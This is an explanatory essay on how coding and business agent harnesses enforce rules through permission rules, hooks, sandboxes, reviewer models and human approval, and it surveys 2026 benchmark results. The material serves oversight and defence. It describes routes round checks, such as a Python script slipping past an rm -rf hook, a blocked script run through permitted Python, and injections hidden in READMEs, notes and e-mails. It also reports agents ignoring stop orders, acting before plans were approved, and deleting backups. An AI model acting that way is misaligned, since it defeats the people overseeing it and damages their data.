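The prompt that the harness assembles for each round usually includes a project file of the team's conventions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reads CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex reads AGENTS.md. Liu points out that the people who know the rules can review such a file and change the agent's behaviour by editing it, without retraining the model. When the history grows too long, the harness first discards old tool results, which takes almost no computation, and then has a model summarise the rest. Summarising loses detail, so an instruction the programmer gave an hour ago, such as to leave the archive folder alone, may no longer be in the prompt when the model chooses its next command.

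When the reply arrives, the harness extracts the command and checks that it is a valid call to an existing tool. If it isn't, the harness blocks it or returns an error to the model, as described in *Boiling the Frog* (2026), an agent safety benchmark.

The harness next checks the permission rules, which in Claude Code are *deny*, *ask* and *allow* rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code tests them in that order and applies the first rule that matches. A rule denying `rm` therefore overrides a rule allowing every shell command.

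The programmer can also attach a *hook*, a script that Claude Code runs at a set point in its cycle. One type of hook runs just before a tool call and can block it. In an example from Anthropic, the script checks the command for `rm -rf` and, if it is there, returns a denial with a short reason. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason, so the model can try something else, such as deleting one named file, which the script permits. Liu considers hooks the main way organisations attach their own policies to a harness, because a hook can write an audit entry, remove personal data or require a second person's approval without any change to the harness.

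A hook of this sort checks only the text of the command. If the model writes a short Python program that deletes the same directory and asks to run it, the hook allows the request because `rm -rf` doesn't appear anywhere in it.

A *sandbox* closes part of that gap by limiting what a running program can do, regardless of the command that started it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that on a user's own machine, the operating system enforces a sandbox that typically confines Codex to the current project's directory, with network access off by default. The Python program could not delete order records stored outside that directory, though it could still delete the whole project. A separate approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. With the setting that OpenAI describes as lower-risk, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Users can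 also turn off both the sandbox and the approvals, which OpenAI calls full access and flags with a sandbox setting whose name begins with "danger".

A company may not want to leave that choice to each employee. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes some of the company's internal settings. A requirements file allows only two sandboxes, one read-only and one limited to the workspace. A managed network policy lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

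Once the command has run, the harness returns its output to the model. A single directory listing or database query can fill the prompt, so harnesses commonly pass the model a short preview and save the rest to disk, where it can look up the parts it needs. If outsiders wrote any of this output, they have another opportunity for prompt injection.

The harness also adds the call and its result to a running record, which Liu calls a *trajectory*. People can use this record to work out later what the agent did, and the harness can use it to resume an interrupted session, but it doesn't block any action. Resuming is safe only if repeating the interrupted action does no further harm. Deleting a directory twice has the same effect as deleting it once, but issuing a refund twice costs the shop another 40 euros. Liu therefore wants every tool that changes shared records to be safe to repeat. Finally,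 the harness counts the round against its limit and either starts another or stops.

Few of these stages can stop an agent from doing something. In Liu's eight-layer scheme, the tool layer determines which capabilities exist, the permission layer controls whether a requested action is allowed, and the orchestration layer can end the run. The other layers mostly supply context, route calls to a model, keep state, or let people start and interrupt the agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six responsibilities (observation, context, control, action, state, and verification and governance), and only the last is mainly about checking.

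### Enforced rules and requests

The programmer could write "never delete directories" in CLAUDE.md instead of using a deny rule, and the model would probably comply. But Anthropic warns that instructions in a prompt or in CLAUDE.md affect what Claude tries to do, not what Claude Code allows.

A model computes its reply from all the text in its prompt. A programmer's instruction not to delete files makes a deletion less likely but can't rule it out, because other text, such as a downloaded README with instructions to clear the directory first, can make it more likely. Claude Code applies a deny rule after the model has finished writing, by comparing the model's request with the rule. It refuses a matching request whether the model misunderstood the task, lost the instruction when the harness shortened the history, or followed a stranger's README.

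Liu describes two ways requests can fail without an attacker. In the first, a user tells an agent to write a plan and wait for approval, but the agent carries out the plan without waiting. In the second, the agent acknowledges an order to stop but carries on, as the OpenClaw agent did in the researcher's inbox. Code can address both. Cline, for example, separates a planning mode from an acting mode. If the harness withholds every tool that changes files until the user switches modes, the model cannot start early. A button that kills the process stops even an agent that would ignore a written order to stop.

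An enforced rule is only as secure as the file that contains it. Claude Code's hooks are entries in settings files, so an agent with write access to its own settings could in principle relax them. Liu warns of a slower version of this problem, in which an injection in one session gets the agent to write something into its memory or its skill files (stored instructions for particular tasks), and later sessions read it as the organisation's own knowledge.

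Requests are still worth writing, because nobody can write a deny rule against needlessly complicated code, and an agent that knows the team's conventions will run into the enforced rules less often.

Some checks are certain to run but may reach the wrong verdict. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a separate reviewer agent, not a person, rules on requests to leave the Codex sandbox. The main agent cannot skip the review, but the verdict is a model's judgement about the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely effects of the action. OpenAI argues that nobody can run a team of agents that stop every few minutes for permission, and that the roles should be separate because the main agent is optimised to complete its task. That is a good reason to separate them, but misleading text could still fool the reviewer, which may have to read some of the same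 material that misled the main agent.

### The harness as source code

In his post of 20 July, Hammant treated the harness as a folder of files that programmers review and deploy like source code. Besides prompts and guardrails, the folder holds a memory policy, planning code and *evals*, which are test tasks for the agent. People observe the running agent and use what they see to revise the files. If the shop's agent deletes the wrong directory after someone removes the deny rule, the shop can look up who removed it and restore the rule.

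Review works better on some of these files than on others. Someone who reads a deny rule can tell fairly precisely which calls it will block. A reviewer can only guess at the effect of a new sentence in AGENTS.md, and has to run the evals before and after the change to find out. The folder also usually doesn't include the model, so if the vendor replaces the model, the agent may behave differently even though the history shows no change to any file.

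*Harness engineering for coding agent users*, by the Thoughtworks engineer Birgitta Böckeler, distinguishes between *computational* and *inferential* controls, as well as between guides and sensors. Computational controls are ordinary programs, such as tests, type checkers and linters (which look for faults in code without running it), that take milliseconds to seconds and give reliable results. Inferential controls use a model, for instance to review code for needless complexity, and are slower, more expensive and less consistent. Böckeler recommends running the fast sensors on every change and keeping the expensive ones for later. She also suggests "a positive kind of prompt injection", in which linter messages include instructions for the agent on how to fix the fault.

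A sensor doesn't necessarily stop faulty work, because the agent can carry on after a test fails. It counts as an external check only if it is paired with something that blocks the work, such as a script that rejects any commit violating the rules about which parts of a program may depend on which.

According to Böckeler, computational sensors reliably find duplicated code, missing test coverage and style violations. Neither type of sensor reliably catches a misdiagnosed fault, an unnecessary feature or a misunderstood instruction, and no sensor can show that code is correct if nobody specified what it should do. Many teams that give their agents a lot of freedom rely on tests the agents wrote, which she thinks isn't good enough yet. In the shop, an agent that treats the return period as starting at purchase, when it starts at delivery, will write the wrong date comparison and then a test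 that confirms it.

Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, discusses a product of over a million lines that an OpenAI team built without typing any code by hand. The team described custom linters, structural tests and agents that tidy up inconsistencies, all aimed at internal quality, but she notes that it did not explain how it checked that the product did what it should. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, considers tests more valuable than specifications for controlling agents, but notes how hard it is to think of every test needed to specify what a program *shouldn't* do. A user who asks for a to-do list made from their e-mail is unlikely to specify that the program must not delete any e-mails.

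### The arithmetic of checking

Even an imperfect check can make a large difference to a long task, because small error rates compound. In the usual illustration, which Liu gives, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of completing 500 is below 1%.

Now add a check that catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and have the agent redo any rejected step until an attempt passes. On each attempt there are three possibilities:

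- The step is right and passes, with probability 0.99.
- The step is wrong and passes anyway, with probability 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001.
- The step is wrong and the check rejects it, with probability 0.009, and the agent tries again at the same odds.

Of the attempts that pass, 0.99/(0.99 + 0.001) = 0.99/0.991, or about 99.9%, are right. The chance that all 100 steps are right is then 0.999^100, or about 90%, and for 500 steps it is about 60%. The check cuts the rate of surviving errors roughly tenfold, so 100 checked steps are about as reliable as 10 unchecked ones. It requires about one extra attempt per hundred steps, plus the computation needed to run the check.

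Several of the assumptions are generous. The easiest to relax is that the check never rejects a correct step. If it also rejects 5% of correct steps at random, the 100-step figure stays at about 90% and the agent makes about six extra attempts instead of one. A check that rejects the same correct step every time does more damage, because the agent either never gets past it or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one that passes.

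Retries also have to be independent, and often they won't be. An agent that has misunderstood the returns policy is likely to make the same mistake on every attempt. If an ordinary test detects that mistake, it will do so every time, and the agent will keep retrying until it reaches its limit, which is inconvenient but safe. A reviewing model that catches the mistake nine times in ten will eventually let it through, with a 65% chance of doing so within ten attempts. If all the agent's errors recurred on every attempt, retrying until something passed would bring the 100-step figure back down to 37%. A harness with a fallible reviewer should therefore allow only a few retries before it stops or refers the matter to a person.

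The steps must also be reversible, or the check must come before they take effect. An agent can undo an edit to a file but can't unsend an e-mail. Checking beforehand is harder because a hook can inspect only the command, not its results.

Reliability seems to fall more slowly when consecutive errors are positively correlated, although Liu writes that it falls faster. If each step still fails 1% of the time overall, correlation concentrates the failures in fewer runs, so more runs finish without any. It does make the bad runs worse, because one early mistake can spoil everything built on it.

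The 90% is an average over ordinary mistakes and a poor measure of security, because an attacker can look for mistakes that the check misses.

### Same model, different harness

To find out what a harness contributes to safety, researchers have to hold the model fixed and change the software around it. Several did so in 2026 and found that the harness can matter a great deal. The evidence is still limited because the researchers staged their own attacks, tested few models and sometimes used very small samples.

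*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison. It tested one model, GLM-5.2, in six coding harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The 23 tasks were legitimate programming jobs with traps in the surrounding files, tools or web pages. In one, the maintenance notes presented emptying a job queue as a necessary part of the repair. The study covered nine security mechanisms, switching each on and off where the harness allowed it, with ten runs per combination and 2,500 runs in all. Programs outside the agent's workspace checked what had changed, so the results didn't depend on the agent's own account. The figures below are the share of these checks that found a harmful effect.

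| Mechanism | Harmful effects with it off | Harmful effects with it on |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve (skips approvals) | 29.2% | 95.6% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% | 1.3% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% | 50.0% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% |
| Marking the project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% |
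| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| Filter for injected instructions | 26.7% | 23.3% |

Each mechanism was tested on its own two to four tasks, so the table doesn't rank them. Network isolation and read-only mode also blocked a lot of legitimate work. The list of forbidden commands did very well in these tests, but an attacker outside the laboratory can choose a command that isn't on it. Only one harness allowed a comparison with the injection filter on and off. That filter looks for explicit injection phrases, while many of the traps read like ordinary project notes.

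The averages combine very different results for different products. Limiting file paths cut harmful effects from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in another harness, gptme, but left them at 97.5% in Claude Code. The gap may exist because Codex enforces the limit with its sandbox, which also restricts any helper program the agent starts.

Lists of permitted commands had a different weakness, because a permitted command could be used to run a blocked script. In one run, the harness Qwen Code blocked an unauthorised checking script. The agent finished the legitimate work and then ran the script through Python, which was on the list. It passed every test of the task but also triggered every harmful effect. In another run, it completed the same task without using the script.

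Approvals made the largest difference, although another model gave them rather than a person. With the same model approving, harmful effects ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex CLI. An approver can refuse only the actions referred to it, and harnesses differ in which actions they refer, which probably accounts for much of that spread.

Many of these protections are off by default. In a wider survey of 40 harnesses, Zhu and colleagues confirmed 205 cases in which a product included one of ten mechanisms, and in 109 of them the user had to enable it. Excluding auto-approve, which is safer off, the user had to enable the protection in 83 of 175 cases.

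A harness built for another purpose can make a model less safe. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models alone and inside five harnesses for scientific work. One test used PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewording a harmful request until the target complies. The attack succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% in a harness. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the figure rose from 10% to between 28% and 66%. In other combinations, the harness made little difference or reduced harmful compliance. A harness may weaken refusals because it surrounds the request with instructions and tool descriptions unlike the conversations in which the model learned to refuse.

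*Enmo Safety* (2026) tested a harness designed to improve safety on Claude Haiku 4.5, using 25 items per benchmark and three runs of each. Injections succeeded 8.0% of the time without the harness and never with it. Harmful answers rose from none without the harness to 2.7% with its final version. On a set of harmless tasks, the model alone refused 77.8%, the first version of the harness raised that to 88.9%, and the final version lowered it to 72.2%. The trial was small, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Across all the items, the final harness fixed three failures and introduced two. Haiku already refused nearly everything harmful, so there was little room for improvement.

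When the same model is run in different finished products, no product is consistently safer. In *SkillHarm* (2026), which hides attacks in skill files, GPT-5.4 was safer in the open-source harness OpenCode than in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.7 was less safe in OpenCode than in Claude Code. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) also found mixed results. Claude Code's pause before running a command gave the model a chance to notice one attack, but GitHub's Copilot CLI did better on a variant of that attack, apparently because its prompt stresses security. A prompt that asks for caution can therefore sometimes work where an enforced pause does not, but only if the model can recognise the danger.

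The harness may matter more as a task goes on. *AgentHazard* (2026) spread harmful tasks over several steps and measured how often agents went along with them. In Claude Code the rate rose from 33.5% at the first step to a peak of 48.3%, and in OpenClaw from 29.9% to 68.1%. Based only on these rates, the paper suggests that OpenClaw places fewer constraints on sequences of actions.

In *HarnessSafe* (2026), the choice of model affected attack success more than the choice of harness did. Attacks on GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded 4.0% of the time in Codex CLI and 5.2% in OpenClaw, a small gap for two products that Hammant puts on opposite sides of his line. In Claude Code, the rate was 1.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 24.7% with Claude Haiku 4.5. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) starts from the same observation and argues that the right strength of enforcement depends on the model, and that each field of application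 also needs its own rules and sequence of checks. It therefore leaves the model unchanged and searches automatically for a harness that suits both the model and the field.

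## Does human approval stop wrong actions?

Zhu and colleagues tested approvals from another model, but many harnesses ask a person instead. A person may have information the harness lacks, such as which directory holds the only copy of the order records, but can also click "yes" without reading.

### Before, afterwards or never

Hammant sorts systems by whether a person can reject an output before it takes effect, only afterwards, or not at all. In the harnessed shop, a clerk must approve a 400-euro refund before any money is sent. A 40-euro refund goes out at once, and a clerk who objects to it after seeing it on a list the next morning can only try to get the money back. In the unharnessed shop, nobody reviews refunds. A user who interrupts an agent partway through a task stops the remaining steps but doesn't undo the finished ones.

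Hammant at first marked every chat product as having no human oversight, because chat has no formal review process such as an approval workflow or a pull request (a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it). He then decided this was wrong, because the user reads the answer before anything happens and can reject it with one more prompt. This gives chat the tightest veto on his chart.

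He is right about the timing, but a person can read an answer without checking it. People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. If the shop's owner asks how long customers have to return a kettle and the model gives the wrong period, she may read the whole answer and still put the wrong period on her website. Hammant's overlay covers only whether a person can refuse, not how often people refuse or whether they refuse the right things.

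### How often people say no

Most of the data comes from Claude Code, which for a long time asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts, and many developed "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

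If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who never makes a mistake approves 99.9% of them, so a 97% approval rate isn't by itself evidence of carelessness. Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules cover a whole language such as Python, which can run almost anything.

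People also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval roughly 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic infers that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do so by watching it and stepping in when needed. It therefore argues against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily improving safety.

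That may be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%), and neither reason has much to do with catching a dangerous command. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input. On its public interface for developers, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

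Anthropic's data covers only its own models, and Claude, which classified the data, tended to report human involvement where there was none. The study of experience included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day and can't have been a typical user. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits when customers leave it running.

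*SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of real coding sessions from outside Anthropic, provides a partial check on the company's figures. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and more often corrected it after it had finished. Claude Code stopped to ask a question in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, a much lower share than Anthropic had reported. The difference matters because Anthropic had presented these questions as an important kind of oversight, but the two groups of users may have worked differently.

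### A planted command

To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

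The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts. This supports the argument that approval becomes routine because nearly every request is harmless and users get used to saying yes. But even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main problem. Many presumably never read the prompts, or read them and didn't see the danger.

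The testers didn't make up for the classifier's weaknesses either. They caught six of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

In the earlier example of an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong, a check that catches 13.6% of errors would raise the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncaught error from 37% to only about 42%.

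*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. Anthropic's testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so a professional might well do better on a real project. Anthropic also published the result to justify changing a default setting. Still, even if the true catch rate were three times the reported one, it would be less than half the classifier's.

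### Twice the changes

A colleague who reviews a finished pull request can take more time than a user facing a permission prompt, but the number of pull requests is rising faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer using AI. Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level.

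| Measure | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers don't seem to have neglected AI-written code more than other code. After the target was set, AI-written code received about 9% more comments than other code by the same author in the same month, and was no less likely to get a human review.

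He and colleagues treat the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. The share that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, fell slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If reviewers had been blocking a lot of obviously broken code and then stopped, somebody would have noticed the breakages and reverted the changes.

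The figures are much weaker evidence about slower damage. A revert happens only if a defect gets through, someone notices it, and that person decides to undo the change instead of patching it. If twice as many defects got through but people noticed half as large a share of them, the revert rate would stay the same. Undiscovered security holes and hard-to-maintain code don't show up at all. And if the number of changes triples while the revert rate stays the same, the number of reverts triples too. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because more lenient reviewers merge more changes.

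He et al. make several of these points themselves. The rates may also have stayed flat because human review wasn't catching many defects in the first place. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) reports that several practitioners at a retreat in June pointed out that nobody in the room could cite data on how many defects manual review catches. Merge and revert rates can't show whether the company in the study gave up very little or the damage hasn't surfaced yet.

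Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. Bodkin and colleagues found that leading AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments on average than those from people, though pull requests from all five merged faster.

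*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates a rate for each project before combining them, so that a few huge projects don't dominate the result. In the median project, almost nothing merged without review. Among projects that did skip reviews, the share of agents' pull requests that merged unreviewed was 69% for tests, 41% for tidying up existing code and 25% for bug fixes. For people's pull requests, the share hardly varied by type. Reviewers in those projects seem to save their attention for riskier changes, which is sensible unless they rely on the unreviewed tests to check other changes.

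### Fewer questions

One remedy for habitual approval is to ask users less often and about more important things. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage with a request when they have an opinion about what it asks, though they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous. For the faulty returns page, a programmer could approve one plan ("change the date comparison, touch nothing else") instead of forty commands.

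*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that adjusts its questions to its user. If the user approves nearly everything, Hedwig stops asking about low-risk plans, but it still asks when a plan involves security-sensitive files. So far its developers have tested it on simulated users, and a 95% approval rate was enough for Hedwig to infer that the user wanted fewer questions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, so by that standard Hedwig would infer that almost all of them want fewer questions, including those who have stopped reading the prompts. The design's safety then depends on the fixed list of risks that always trigger a question.

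Asking less often also does not help the fresh testers who missed five commands in six. The remaining prompts would have to make the danger easier to see, for instance by showing that a command will delete 12,000 order records instead of showing only the command.

### A model as approver

Anthropic uses a classifier model to make most approval decisions in Claude Code. In August 2026, it made the classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The classifier judges each action that simpler rules haven't already allowed, using only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for a bad action, and it doesn't see the web pages or files the agent has read, where a prompt injection would be. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

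The classifier's 89% was for clearly dangerous commands. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, that version missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request, which isn't permission to overwrite the shared code's history.

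Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Whether the classifier is an improvement overall depends partly on how many people review that carefully.

Anthropic offers two more comparisons, both weaker than the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose which mode to use, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs. The company also commissioned a test of prompt injections, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models with the classifier on. Only 0.09% succeeded with no checks, so the models were already resisting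 nearly every attack and few were left for the classifier to stop.

The same test is more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

### Tests written before the work

A person can also exercise judgement before the agent starts, by writing down what a correct result would be. Suppose the shop allows returns for 14 days after delivery. Before asking for a repair, the programmer writes a test that checks whether a kettle bought on 1 March and delivered on 5 March is still returnable on 19 March. Code that counts from the purchase date will fail this test, however convincing it looks. Automation bias is less of a problem here, because the programmer has no proposal to accept yet.

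*Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) uses a strict version of this method to evaluate coding agents. The acceptance checks exist before the agent starts and stay hidden from it, so it can't write code merely to satisfy them. Some tasks require the agent to write tests. For these, the evaluators deliberately break the program, in one case by removing the code that verifies the signature on a login token. If the agent's tests still pass on the broken program, they don't test what they should, and the agent fails.

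One participant at the Thoughtworks retreat was willing to outsource everything except the acceptance criteria, though acceptance criteria can be as incomplete as any other tests.

### Diagnose, but don't decide

Kief Morris, who attended the same retreat, reported a rule that operations teams use for their agents: "diagnose, yes; decide, no." The agent may read logs, compare measurements and propose a cause, but a person chooses the remedy. Attendees also heard about an agent that ran low on disk space and deleted backups to make room. Under Morris's rule, that agent would have reported the shortage, and someone who knew what the backups were for would have decided what to delete. The rule is most secure when the agent has read-only credentials.

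Choosing a remedy takes more thought than clicking "approve", which is probably why the rule works better than a permission prompt. The rule doesn't remove automation bias, because a person who believes a wrong diagnosis will often choose the wrong remedy. It also delays repairs, since a fault that occurs overnight can't be fixed until somebody wakes up.

Morris had also found that line-by-line code review no longer worked as a safeguard, and that teams were focusing on acceptance criteria beforehand and automated checks afterwards. Hammant takes this as a warning about his own chart, where a product can have a veto "before it counts" that stops very little.

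Even a reviewer who rarely rejects anything may learn something from reading the requests. Hammant quotes Abby Bangser's point that "removing humans from the loop also removes organisational and product learning." A clerk who reads every refund request will notice when six customers in a week report cracked kettles from the same delivery. If an agent instead settles each complaint, correctly and for under 50 euros, the shop's staff may not find out about the bad batch.

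Programmers can lose this knowledge too. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were not significantly faster on average and ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, which are the skills a reviewer needs.

Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension meaningless. That is too strong for refunds, because a clerk who knows what a kettle costs can reject a 400-euro refund for one without understanding how the agent arrived at the figure. It is closer to the truth for code. Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors at AI laboratories pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If nobody on the team could, work on that piece would stop until someone could.

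## What can an organisation know about a harness its vendor built?

The online shop in the earlier examples wrote its own refund limit and can read the code that enforces it. Many retailers would instead rent an agent, often as part of their customer-relationship management (CRM) system, the software that stores a business's customer and order records. The vendor then writes the harness and runs it on its own servers, and the shop fills in a settings page. If the agent refunds 400 euros for a kettle, the shop loses the money, but the vendor holds most of the evidence about what went wrong.

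### The settings page

Salesforce, which sells CRM software and an agent platform called Agentforce, says on its website that customers decide which jobs an agent does, how freely it may improvise and when it must hand over to a person. Before the agent goes live, customers can test it on synthetic data and attack it to look for weaknesses. Rob Katz, who co-leads the company's responsible AI team, says they can't see or edit the layer beneath those settings, which he calls "baseline non-configurable capabilities". Salesforce also builds in other fixed layers, including content filters and hidden safety prompts.

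Salesforce also says it keeps interaction data for at most 30 days and then permanently deletes it. This protects the privacy of the shop's customers. But if one of them disputes a refund in the third month, the shop can reconstruct the conversation only from records it kept itself.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) describes a similar product, HubSpot's Breeze agents. A user fills in fields in a prompt template that HubSpot wrote, sets the agent's tool permissions, and chooses whether its actions need approval. Actions need approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for instance when a record changes, can run in the background without it. HubSpot selects the model automatically and offers only OpenAI models. It reports that an outside firm tested the product for security holes, but publishes neither the method nor the results. Staufer and colleagues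 found no documented way to stop a running Breeze agent.

Neither description mentions a way for a customer to read the vendor's own prompts, see how the harness shortens a long conversation, or learn when the vendor last changed either. Products also differ in what they let a customer log. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, ten show a detailed record of each action and six show only a summary of the model's reasoning. For many of the business products, public information doesn't show whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

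### Does a hidden check count?

Hammant counts these products as harnessed because the rig exists, even though the customer "can't see much of it".

This is plainly right for some checks. Breeze's default approval step is an external check that the shop's own clerk operates, so the shop knows it exists. Salesforce's hidden filters are also external checks, but the examples it gives block offensive language and reject sexually explicit prompts, so neither would stop a politely worded 400-euro refund.

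The difficult case is a hidden check that the vendor says covers refunds. The shop can ask the agent for 400 euros in the test environment and see it refuse, but it can't tell why. The refusal could come from code that compares the amount with a limit, or from a hidden prompt telling the model never to refund more than 50 euros. The two look the same until a customer's e-mail contains a prompt injection, which can override the prompt but not the code. If the shop tries its own injections and one succeeds, it learns that the limit was only an instruction in a prompt. If they all fail, it has learnt very little, because a real attacker may think of a better one.

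Hammant's classification is therefore defensible as a description of the product, but it isn't much use to a deployer, who has to trust the vendor about the checks that matter most. The shop would be safer calling the deployment harnessed only for the checks it runs itself or can verify.

One such check can be on the shop's side. If the vendor's agent reaches the payment account through a key that permits no refund above 50 euros, the shop knows the largest possible refund without knowing anything about the vendor's harness. (It also needs a daily total, or the agent can pay out 50 euros a hundred times.)

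### Summaries that nobody can read

In a long conversation, the harness eventually replaces the older messages with a summary. Liu accepts that these summaries usually preserve enough for the agent to continue its work, but he is concerned about what happens when somebody later has to explain a decision. Some vendors produce the summary on their own servers and return it in an encoded form. His example is OpenAI's Responses API, which other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. The summaries it returns are unreadable to people by design.

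Suppose a customer sends a photograph of the cracked kettle, argues about delivery for an hour, and is then refused for lack of evidence. A clerk could check whether a readable summary still mentioned the photograph. If the summary is encoded, the clerk can see the photograph and the refusal in the transcript, but can't establish whether the model had any trace of the photograph when it refused. Liu says the question is now whether anyone can characterise what the summary kept, rather than whether it lost information. That is a serious problem for a public body that may have to justify a decision months later.

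A vendor could return a readable summary alongside the encoded one, so Liu's claim that the defect is structural rather than something to patch seems too strong. He himself recommends that buyers demand summaries they can inspect. Where they can't get them, he wants the harness to record at least which model and prompt configuration produced the summary. A company that calls the interface from its own code can also keep the original messages, but one that rents a finished agent can do so only if the vendor exports them. Even a readable summary shows only what text the model received, not why it refused.

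### What vendors publish

The AI Agent Index is the most careful count of what vendors disclose. Staufer and colleagues selected 30 widely used, general-purpose agents and looked for 45 items of information about each that were publicly available on 31 December 2025. Eight of the items concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, or 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries.

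| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow products | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Business products, the kind the shop would rent, have the most gaps. Across all 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information about third-party testing. Only four had a safety document about the agent itself and not just its model. Security certifications are more common, and only five agents had none documented. But a certification such as SOC 2 is based on an auditor's examination of how a company protects data, so the shop can't learn from it whether a customer's e-mail could get the agent to issue a refund.

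Staufer and colleagues read documents and ran no tests of their own, so a vendor with an empty entry may still have done something they did not find. They gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four companies responded in substance. They also excluded specialised agents, so these figures may overstate or understate disclosure for products that only answer customers. A large customer may learn more under a confidentiality agreement.

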